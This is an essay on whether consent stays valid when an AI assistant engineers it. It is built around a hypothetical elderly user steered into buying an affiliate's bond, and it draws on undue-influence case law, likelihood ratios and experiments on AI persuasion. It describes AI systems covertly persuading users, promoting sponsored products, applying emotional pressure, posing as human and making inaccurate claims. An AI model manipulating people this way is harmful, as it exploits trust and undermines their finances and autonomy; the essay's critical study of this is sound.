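# Whether consent is valid when an AI can engineer it

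## Why an engineered yes is a problem

Courts can set aside a gift, contract or will for undue influence, which means that someone misused influence over another person to obtain it. English judges have worked on the doctrine since at least 1807, mostly in disputes about parents, solicitors, spiritual advisers and husbands, and Australian and American courts have their own versions. Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what makes consent valid, so that it gives another person permission or binds the person who agrees. In the older cases, the party with the influence was always human. AI systems now talk with people every day, advise them and handle their money, and a company may profit from the systems' recommendations. Judges and designers therefore have to work out whether an agreement is valid when software obtained it.

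In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 78, has talked daily for two years with an AI assistant that also handles her bills. The assistant recommends that she move £60,000 of her £90,000 savings into a bond sold by an affiliate of the deployer, the company that provides the assistant to her and is responsible for how it is set up. Ruth reads and understands the terms. She agrees, and afterwards she says she is glad.

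Nobody threatened her, nobody had to lie to her, and she is not confused. If something is wrong with her consent, it is how she came to give it, and most of the usual checks on consent don't test for that.

### What consent does and when it counts

By saying yes, Ruth permits the affiliate to take her £60,000. Before she agreed, anyone who took it would have wronged her. The philosopher Tom Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this permissive consent and describes it as releasing people from duties. Ruth is also now party to a contract, so she cannot demand the money back merely because she has changed her mind. Her consent cancels only the duty not to take her money and leaves any other duty in place. For example, a client who lets a broker choose the fund can still complain if the broker chooses carelessly.

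Not every yes has these effects. Dougherty mentions the familiar conditions that the person be informed, free and competent. A. John Simmons gave a longer list in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998): the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily, and what they agree to must be acceptable (in most legal systems an agreement to become a slave binds nobody). Ruth knows the terms, she meant to agree, her mind is sound and a bond is a lawful thing to buy. Only voluntariness remains in question. Simmons puts coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage under that heading, though they are quite different problems.

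### Undue influence without threats, lies or confusion

Duress is the crudest of them. In the leading English authority, the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), Lord Nicholls recalled that duress originally covered little more than physical violence. The courts of equity, which developed alongside the common law to correct its harshness, went further. They asked "how the intention was produced", a phrase of Lord Eldon's from 1807, and refused to let a transaction stand if the means were unacceptable. Some of those means involve overt pressure and overlap with modern duress, but others require no overt act. In these cases, one person comes to trust or depend on another and is disposed to agree to whatever the other proposes, and the other takes unfair advantage. The claimant need not prove a threat or illegitimate pressure, which Oxford University Press' *Audio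 recording 18.1 transcript* for law students highlights as the difference from duress.

Deception, which lawyers call misrepresentation, gives a person false beliefs about a deal. Ruth's assistant may have described the rate, the term, the risk and the seller accurately. A real assistant might well distort some of these facts, and then she would have an easier claim. But accurate descriptions do not clear the deployer. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's undue influence.

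Incapacity concerns the abilities of the person who agrees. *Gary Alexander MacDougall v Lloyd Philip Thomas & Ors* (2026), a High Court case about a widow's gifts and will, states the current test for lifetime gifts, which is whether the giver could understand the transaction once someone had explained its general purport. The understanding required rises with the stakes. A trivial present requires little, but giving away one's only valuable asset requires as much as making a will. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) sets out the different test that the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies to many other decisions. Under that test, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in its functioning, leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Even if Ruth, after two years of daily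 talk, no longer really weighs what the assistant recommends, her fondness for it would hardly count as an impairment of the brain.

So Ruth may have no claim in duress, misrepresentation or incapacity. The nearest human parallel, the Court of Appeal case *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), suggests that she could still have one in undue influence. Dennis Pritler was a retired teacher in his seventies who lived alone. A neighbour, Susan Osborn, found him in distress outside a supermarket and began to look after him. She shopped for him and cooked his meals, and he authorised her to draw on his bank account, which she did mainly to pay his bills. In the autumn of 1999 he gave her £297,005, nearly 91.6% of his liquid assets. The trial judge found that he had raised the idea himself, more than once, over about a year, that he could still judge what he wanted, and that she had neither pressed nor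 prompted him. The judge upheld the gift, but the Court of Appeal set it aside.

Some of its reasons apply to Ruth better than others. Nobody had told Mr Pritler how much he was giving, or that cashing in the investments would expose him to a tax bill of almost £50,000, and he had taken no advice from anyone. Ruth knows her figure, so the deployer can answer that point, as Mrs Osborn could not. But the bond was the assistant's idea, not Ruth's, and the company behind the assistant stood to gain. Ruth also gets something for her money, which Mr Pritler did not, and a court would want to know how good the bond was, although the House of Lords has confirmed that a claimant need not have lost by the deal. The reason that applies best to Ruth is in a sentence Lord Justice Ward quoted from the textbook *Snell's Equity*: "The problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence."

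The obvious objection is that an adult who knows what she is doing is entitled to do it, and that a court insults her by rescuing her from her own decision. Lord Justice Bowen answered this objection in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), where a woman had given almost all her property to the religious sisterhood she had joined. He found no duress and no lack of mental power, and he accepted that she had an absolute right to dispose of her property. He described the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient". On this view, Ruth stays free to buy bonds, and the question is whether this seller may keep her money. This answer is good but incomplete, because if Ruth truly wants the bond, a rule that stops the affiliate from selling it to her deprives her of something. Lord Nicholls himself began from the fact that people try to influence one another's decisions all the time.

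### Void, voidable, and the kind of transaction

Undue influence, like duress and misrepresentation, makes a contract voidable, which means it binds until the wronged party has it set aside, whereas a void contract never had any effect. The choice belongs to the person who consented, according to the Australian textbook chapter *Undue influence* (CAUL OER Collective). She can lose it by waiting too long. The main remedy is rescission, which undoes the contract, though a court may order compensation instead.

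The distinction makes a defective yes commercially valuable. According to the High Court, a transaction that an agent makes without authority is void. If Ruth's assistant had moved the £60,000 without asking, and if judges treated it like a human agent, the transfer would have had no effect from the start. Because the assistant asked first, the deployer gets a contract that stands until somebody challenges it.

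Ruth is unlikely to challenge her consent while she is glad she gave it. In cases of human influence, the challenge tends to come after the influence has ended or the giver has died. Mr Pritler's cousin sued after his death. In *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), where the UK Supreme Court applied the *Etridge* principles, a new partner had persuaded an emotionally vulnerable woman to exchange her mortgage-free home and her savings for a property he was building. She contested the later remortgage of that property after the relationship had ended and the bank had begun possession proceedings. Ruth still talks to her assistant every morning. A remedy that depends on her complaint will do little for her while the influence lasts, especially if the influence also makes her content.

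The kind of transaction also matters. Ruth's bond is a contract, in which each side gives something. If she had simply given the deployer £60,000, that would have been a lifetime gift, which takes effect at once and brings her nothing in return. The gift would be voidable on the same ground, and a court would find it harder to explain by ordinary motives. A will differs from both because it takes effect only at death, and the person who made it can revoke it until then.

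The English rule for wills is also much narrower. The Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, describes undue influence over a will as coercion, meaning pressure that overpowers the person's mind without convincing them. The challenger has to prove it, usually from circumstantial evidence and always after the main witness has died. An assistant that *convinced* Ruth to leave her estate to the deployer would seem to fall outside this rule, so a more convincing system would make the will harder to challenge. The Commission thinks the present rule protects vulnerable people too little. It has recommended that courts be able to infer undue influence where there are reasonable grounds to suspect it, and that whoever relies on the will should then have to show that it reflected the person's "own freely formed intentions". That wording would cover a machine that convinces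 people without coercing them.

The Commission also wants a clear distinction between influence and understanding. It found that people were contesting wills by claiming that the dead person had not understood them, when the real worry was that the person had fully understood the will but it reflected someone else's intentions.

### What a yes is worth as evidence

Ordinarily a yes is good evidence. If a customer buys a product after hearing the terms, that is some reason to think the product suits them. The strength of this evidence depends on how often people say yes to products that don't suit them. The likelihood ratio measures that strength. Here it is how many times more likely a person is to say yes if the product suits them than if it doesn't.

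Likelihood ratio = (chance of a yes if the product suits) ÷ (chance of a yes if it does not)

Odds that it suits, after the yes = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a seller gets a yes from 80% of the people a bond suits and 10% of the people it doesn't. The ratio is 8. Now suppose a persuasive AI system gets a yes from 95% of both groups. The ratio is 1, so a yes doesn't change the odds that the bond suits the person. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

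Take 100 people like Ruth, and say the bond suits 20 of them. The human seller signs up 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80, so the bond suits two in three of the seller's buyers. The system signs up 19 of the 20 and 76 of the 80. All 95 are willing, but the bond suits only one in five of them. That is the same proportion as in the original 100, so a signature obtained by the system is no evidence that the bond suits the buyer.

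| | Yes if it suits | Yes if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Share of buyers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seller | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| Persuasive system | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| Discerning adviser | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% |

The table includes the discerning adviser to show that a high rate of agreement is not a problem in itself. The adviser persuades suitable buyers as often as the system does, yet a yes given to the adviser is the most informative in the table. A yes loses its value when it no longer depends on whether the person had reason to give it. Engineered consent, in this sense, is agreement produced by means that would have worked equally well for a proposal the person had good reason to refuse.

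Confirmation does not help much once the ratio has fallen to 1. Mrs Osborn asked Mr Pritler whether he was sure, and a deployer could likewise have the assistant ask Ruth three times and record each answer. But if the assistant's influence would get anyone to say yes all three times, whether or not the bond suited them, the three answers are no better evidence than one. Her gladness would be reassuring only if people with unsuitable bonds were less likely to report it, and the assistant keeps talking to all of them after the sale, so it can influence those reports too.

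A ratio of 1 does not prove that Ruth's own consent is bad. She may be one of the 19 for whom the bond is right, and she might have bought it from a leaflet. The ratio measures how much an observer can infer from a yes, and concluding that the yes has no force requires further argument.

Consent is also more than evidence of what suits people, since adults have to keep even their bad bargains. One reason to defer to their choices is that they usually know their own affairs best, which is roughly how the Law Commission defends the freedom to leave property as one likes. That reason weakens when the choice no longer responds to what the person knows. But Lord Justice Bowen started instead from the fact that the property was hers to deal with as she chose. If ownership alone makes a yes binding, then a yes that reveals little about what suits her might still bind her, and the objection to the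 deployer would have to rest on the deployer's conduct.

How close present systems come to equal rates of agreement is an empirical question. Whatever the answer, settling Ruth's case requires deciding which kinds of influence invalidate consent, who has to prove that such influence was present, and what could restore confidence in her yes.

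## How far AI systems can shape what people agree to

Experimenters have found that one conversation with an AI model can change what a large minority of people choose, even when the experimenters picked the favoured option at random. They have found nothing close to a system that could obtain consent at will, meaning one that could get almost anyone to agree to almost any proposal, whether or not the person had reason to accept it.

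The size of such an effect depends on the comparison. Some people would buy Ruth's bond after reading a leaflet, so their purchases aren't part of the assistant's effect. The neutral baseline is the rate at which comparable people accept the same proposal after a plain presentation. If 30 in 100 accept after the plain presentation and 50 in 100 accept after talking to the assistant, the assistant has added 20 percentage points. Many experiments approximate this baseline with a control group that chats with an AI about something unrelated.

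### Volume of arguments and personal tailoring

Most of the evidence on persuasion by argument comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political statement with one of 19 models and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told simply to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points further than the control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, more than models told to use storytelling or appeal to the person's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those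 conversations were inaccurate.

AI models can produce claims faster than humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited the models to replies of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, the advantage over coached debaters disappeared. A model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it. Listeners were poor at spotting false claims, and their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

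An honest system can also shape what people agree to by choosing which true things to say. If there are hundreds of true things to say about a bond, it can pick the 37 that favour buying. The experiments don't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the number of claims.

Personal tailoring did much less than many people feared. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. But Ruth's assistant has learned far more than nine facts from two years of conversation and bank statements. *Tailored to you* (2026) came a little closer to her situation by studying 992 people who asked models for advice every day for five days. Those whose model drew on earlier conversations or an intake survey differed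 from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. These differences concern how people use a model and leave open whether a model that knows someone well gets more agreement from them.

### Attachment and repeated contact

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) is the most direct test of whether attachment to an AI produces compliance, but it is also one of the smallest. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed to be human, one of which was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers installed the AI's app and four installed the human's. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the AI. The partners recommended different apps, so the apps may explain some of the gap. The AI also pretended to be a person, which Ruth's assistant does not. The result makes it plausible that a week's attachment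 can produce compliance, but it is too weak to support an estimate of how much.

Some companion apps apply emotional pressure. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers collected 1,200 of the apps' replies to users saying goodbye and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, such as telling the user they were leaving too soon or implying that the companion would suffer. An AI model played the users in this exercise, so the replies show how the apps behave but not how people respond.

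In one experiment, weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's opinions far less than a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom-built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of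 $1,500.

This is good evidence that quiet persuasion in the background of ordinary use is weak. The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among the people it reached. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people very little. Ruth's assistant doesn't have to rely on passing remarks, because it handles her bills and can recommend a bond to her directly.

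Repeated contact could also protect people, if they learn which advisers to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five factual questions with an AI adviser. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time, against 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback the figures were 48% and 38%, so an adviser with a perfect record was no more persuasive. The experiment tested only a short history of five questions. But Ruth may not find out for years whether the bond was a good one, and until then she is like the participants who got no feedback.

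### Control of what the user sees

An assistant that shops or invests for someone also decides which options appear and in what order. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular ebook readers, who each chose a book from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

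| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that hid its persuasion | 40.7% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that persuaded, no labels | 61.2% |

Position did little on its own. The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, and so could the difference made by the warning and labels. The conversation about the books did change what people chose. The researchers chose the sponsored titles at random, so those titles were no better suited to the readers than the rest, but the chatbot still nearly tripled their share. In the unlabelled version, fewer than a quarter of people noticed any steering.

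The readers could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between those the chatbot had persuaded and those who had only searched. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, only about 5% of those the chatbot had persuaded switched from the book to the dollar. This bears on Ruth's gladness, because people stood by choices the system had steered as firmly as by other choices, so standing by a choice is poor evidence that nobody steered it. But little was at stake, since most of the readers preferred a dollar to the book.

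### Training that rewards approval

All these systems had instructions to persuade. A developer might get a similar result unintentionally, because developers commonly train assistants partly on which replies people prefer, and people may prefer replies that make decisions for them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's value judgments or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic. A severe risk of distorting reality, the most common severe risk, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

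A system trained to earn a thumbs-up might therefore drift towards such conversations. This is an inference from observational data, and a user who asks for a ready-made decision and gets one will naturally approve. Jones and colleagues offer a hint of the same effect, since flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success in their conversations. But a result from Velez and colleagues points the other way. They scored replies with a model that predicts what users like, and the covert chatbot's replies scored higher than openly persuasive ones. Training for approval may thus favour a gentler style, which persuaded hardly anyone in their experiment.

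Training AI systems specifically to persuade makes them more persuasive. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues built a model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points and that of leading commercial models by about 0.6.

### Choices with consequences

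Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions, but consent is an act. *Artificial Influence* (2023) treated persuasion that changes attitudes as the main concern, because it held that attitudes closely reflect what people do. Later evidence casts doubt on this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get signatures, although it still added 16 points.

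Most of the people who signed because of the conversation already supported the cause, whereas the opinion changes came mostly from people who didn't. So these systems seem better at getting people to act on an existing inclination than against one. This is only slightly reassuring in a case like Ruth's, because someone with savings usually wants to do something sensible with them, and an assistant can direct that inclination toward its owner's product.

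In the experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues also gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over a control conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects fade. When the researchers returned to the political participants five to ten months later, the change in opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation study, they detected no effect on a new donation. This is reassuring for opinions but less so for contracts, because the persuasion only has to last until the buyer signs, although a buyer who is no longer persuaded is more likely to complain.

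*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested decisions closer to Ruth's, although they were hypothetical. In financial or emotional scenarios, 233 people chose among one good option and three harmful ones after talking to either a neutral assistant or one with a hidden aim to promote a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, about 60% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option with the manipulative assistants, compared with roughly a third with the neutral one (the paper gives both 28.3% and 35.8%). In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with someone close, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little difference to these rates. More than three-quarters of the participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

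People who are only imagining a purchase have little reason to check the advice, so the real rate could be a good deal lower. In the experiments with real outcomes, participants risked only a pound, a free book or an email address. Someone deciding about two-thirds of their savings might examine the proposal much harder, or might rely more on a trusted adviser because deciding alone is frightening.

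### Good proposals and bad ones

When an AI engineers consent, a person is equally likely to agree whether or not they have reason to, so their agreement is no evidence that they do (a likelihood ratio of 1). Quizzes can roughly measure this ratio by comparing how often an AI persuades people to accept right answers, which stand in for proposals they have reason to accept, with how often it persuades them to accept wrong ones.

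Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid 888 people for correct answers to two-option questions. Some worked alone. The others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human whom the researchers paid for success, and the persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random. Dividing the rates they report gives these ratios:

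| Persuader | Chose the right answer when urged to | Chose the wrong answer when urged to | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worked alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.4 |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.8 |

The human persuaders and Claude both lowered the ratio, and Claude lowered it more, to 1.8. That is still well above 1, and most people kept the right answer when Claude argued against it. People also grew warier. Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people stopped accepting its wrong answers.

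People's existing knowledge seems to keep the ratio up. Jones and colleagues used questions so hard that a separate group of students got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. On these questions, the AI persuaded people of false answers about as easily as true ones, except when they had been very confident beforehand. That implies a ratio near 1 for questions people cannot judge for themselves. Most buyers probably cannot judge whether a particular bond will default, but they can judge whether they will need the money next year. A buyer may therefore be able to refuse a bond that ties up money she needs, but not one that is merely too risky.

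### Averages and susceptible people

People vary widely in how much an AI influences them, which average effects can hide. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that some participants followed Claude on one question in ten and others on every question. In the contest with human experts, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. That share is much higher than the average shift in points would suggest, although some of these people may have moved only slightly, from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

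Predicting who will give way is harder. Sabour and colleagues found that people with low self-esteem made harmful choices slightly more often in the financial scenarios. In the Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of disempowerment rose with the user's vulnerability, attachment to the assistant and dependence on it. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Such users may be easier to influence, or they may bring up the subjects on which assistants go wrong, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

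The experiments probably understate the effect on the most susceptible people, because they exclude or fail to recruit the kind of people courts mainly see. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, and the romance experiment screened for severe distress, as research ethics requires. Online survey panels also probably include few people like Dennis Pritler, the isolated retired teacher who gave away most of his savings.

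### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

People who expect AI to become superhumanly persuasive often point to exceptionally persuasive humans, such as cult leaders and con artists, who have convinced people to give up their savings and leave their families. They argue that this shows people can be persuaded to go that far, and that a machine with the same skill could talk to millions of people at once.

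The contest with debaters supports part of this. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of individual human performance, counting some debaters both before and after coaching. The highest was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9, so persuasion can exceed what the best humans achieve, at least in text. But the same contest casts doubt on the argument's starting point. Randomly recruited members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, and elite debaters, despite years of training, by only 8.3. If skill in argument makes so little difference, cult leaders probably owe their results to other things, such as isolation, dependence and time. A 14-minute conversation between strangers involves none of these, but a daily companion could supply at least dependence and time.

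Sceptics expect the limit on AI persuasion to be low because people resist and circumstances vary. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and they noted that some theories of communication imply hard limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. People also resisted in the field experiment, where users of the covert chatbot rated it more biased and were less willing to keep using it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation can help, although a warning had little effect on the book buyers. In ordinary life, most people never start a conversation in which an AI might persuade them.

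The last point is the sceptics' strongest argument about elections, but it matters much less for consent. A voter can go a whole year without mentioning basic income to a chatbot, whereas agreement to a transaction, such as buying a bond, nearly always follows an open request, and open requests produce the large effects. The forecast of a cult leader in every phone assumes long relationships and high stakes, which the experiments have barely tested. The low ceiling is well supported for brief conversations about politics, but neither side has much data on trusted assistants that ask for money.

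### What "at will" can mean today

The claim that an AI can engineer consent is false when applied to one person. The most persuasive version of the bookshop still failed to persuade 39% of people, even though the choice cost them nothing, and no published result would let a deployer count on Ruth agreeing.

A weaker claim holds for a company with many users and a cheap proposal. It can get more people to accept whichever proposal it chooses, but it can't choose who accepts. A lottery picked the bookshop's sponsored titles from the whole catalogue, and about 39 more people in every 100 bought one when using the chatbot than when using a search engine.

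## Which influences spoil consent, and whether the power alone does

Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation invalidates consent, but they agree far less about which influences are manipulative. Robert Noggle surveys this dispute, and takes a side in it, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Most of the philosophers he covers place manipulation between coercion, which nobody used on Ruth, and rational persuasion, which does not spoil consent.

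Noggle's example of a crowded subway car counts against one defence of Ruth's assistant. The defence is that the assistant had to describe the bond somehow, and any description pushes a customer one way or the other, so picking the one that sells can hardly be manipulative. In Noggle's example, the car is so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. He is still to blame for bumping his rival on purpose, even though some bumping was inevitable.

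### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Under this definition, whether Ruth's assistant manipulated her depends on facts she may not have. She knows it recommended the bond, but it may have chosen the bond for the profit margin, or tried several phrasings on other customers and kept the one that sold best. She couldn't easily have discovered either.

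Much manipulation is open, however. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and people who are made to feel guilty often know what the other person wants. The definition also makes the problem too easy to fix, because if secrecy spoils Ruth's consent, disclosure should repair it. But when Salvi and colleagues added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to their persuasive bookshop chatbot, they found no reliable difference in what people chose. A deployer could therefore publish its methods, no longer count as manipulating anyone under this definition, and sell about as many bonds as before.

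Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, of which lying is only one kind. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives an early version, in which beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards and a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on what matters less. Ruth's beliefs about the bond may all be true, but if the assistant mentioned the interest rate five times and the lock-in period once, she knows about both and thinks mostly about the rate. Her trust may be misplaced too, because two years of good conversation and punctually paid bills are rather weak evidence that the assistant gives sound investment advice.

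Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards count. Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential version, which uses the manipulator's own. On this version, a salesman who sincerely believes that everyone should be wildly excited about bonds is not manipulating the customers he excites. Others use objective standards, which are easier to apply to software that may have no such beliefs.

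Even so, some manipulation involves no trick. If a friend says he will sulk unless you lend him money, your belief that he will may be accurate and your discomfort appropriate. This is pressure, which penalizes refusal but stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will otherwise be upset with him. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver wrote that a manipulator stops trying to convince and sets out to "procure or engineer the needed assent".

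Ruth might well agree to the bond to avoid disappointing something she talks to every morning. If the assistant has hinted that it would be hurt, as some companion apps do when users say goodbye, it has pressured her. If it has never shown disappointment, the pressure account explains little about her case. The account also doesn't cover Iago, who ruins Othello with a planted handkerchief and a few suggestions and doesn't need to pressure him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

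The simplest repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but that doesn't explain why one word covers both. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no definition will work. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles operating a machine. The signs include exploiting someone's weaknesses, being opaque, having effects the person doesn't want, and departing from what one would expect in the situation. By these signs, the assistant would probably count as fairly manipulative. But applying this view to consent still requires deciding how much manipulation is too much, because the affiliate either may keep Ruth's £60,000 or may not.

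### Mistakes and co-opted reasoning

Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that every manipulator induces a mistake. A trick produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement. For example, a nagged parent buys a phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

On this account, the assistant manipulates Ruth only if she makes a mistake. She may give in even though she thinks she should keep her savings within reach, or she may overrate the assistant as a financial adviser. If the bond is right for her and she sees why, she has made no mistake and the assistant has not manipulated her, however skilful the conversation was.

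The theory is weakest in its treatment of pressure. Someone who lends £20 to a sulking friend may correctly judge that peace is worth £20, in which case the friend has manipulated him without causing a mistake. Cohen doubts this part of the theory as well. De Marco and Davies, the editors of a special issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled for September 2026, had Cohen and Noggle reply to each other. Another worry is that people experience manipulation as a violation and not merely as an error. If Ruth had overrated the bond on her own, she would have made the same mistake, but nobody would have wronged her.

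Massimo Renzo's account comes closer to that experience. In his view, a manipulator uses the other person's reasoning for his own ends rather than switching it off. The manipulator interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does something she lacks good reason to do or does the right thing for the wrong reason.

This account describes Ruth better than the others do. She read the terms, weighed them and reached a conclusion, but if the assistant selected what she weighed, it used her careful thinking to sell her the bond. If it got her to buy out of gratitude, she would have a complaint even if the bond suited her. The textbook sentence that Lord Justice Ward quoted in Mr Pritler's case, about a lack of independence rather than of understanding, fits Renzo's account very well.

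Renzo's account has its own difficulties. "Reasons" might mean the reasons Ruth actually has or the reasons as she sees them, and her consent could pass Renzo's test on one reading and fail it on the other. Another difficulty is the case of Tonya, who has left an abusive partner and feels tempted to go back. Her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her away, which seems to help her follow her reasons. Renzo replies that Irving still imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether to pursue her own goal. That may explain why Irving does something slightly wrong. But hardly anyone would conclude that Tonya's decision to stay away is invalid, so manipulation can be wrong without invalidating the decision it produces.

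### Present endorsement and past history

Ruth says she is glad she bought the bond. Harry Frankfurt, in his work on free will from the 1970s, held roughly that a desire is a person's own if she wants it to move her, whatever caused it. Ruth passes this test, but an addict who hates his craving does not. An advantage of this view is that our desires can be our own even though we owe most of them to parents, friends and advertisers.

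The best-known objection comes from a pair of cases by Alfred Mele, which *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) uses as its starting point. Chuck enjoys killing people. As a young man he enjoyed torturing animals but had misgivings, and he worked to harden himself until the misgivings were gone. Sally was a kind woman until brainwashers gave her Chuck's values overnight. Both now fully endorse what they want, yet most people blame only Chuck. If they are right, endorsing a desire when acting on it is not enough to make someone blameworthy, and it also matters how the person came to have their values.

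Philosophers disagree about which part of Sally's history matters. On "bypassing" views, what matters is that her new attitudes bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life. Other philosophers think it matters that she is carrying out the plan of another agent, who manipulated her. The usual objection to this second view is a version of the case in which a freak natural force, such as a magnetic storm, changes Sally in exactly the same way. She seems no more to blame for what she does next than if someone had manipulated her.

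A manipulator's involvement may matter more to the validity of consent than to responsibility, because consent determines what one person is allowed to do to another. If a storm had left Ruth with a craving for bonds, a seller who knew nothing of it could reasonably rely on her order, but a seller who had caused the craving could not.

Ruth is not much like Sally, whose brainwashers rewired her overnight without engaging her capacities to listen, compare and decide. Ruth used those capacities when the assistant talked to her. Mele's cases show that Ruth's gladness doesn't prove her consent sound, but they don't show that anything was wrong with how she came to give it.

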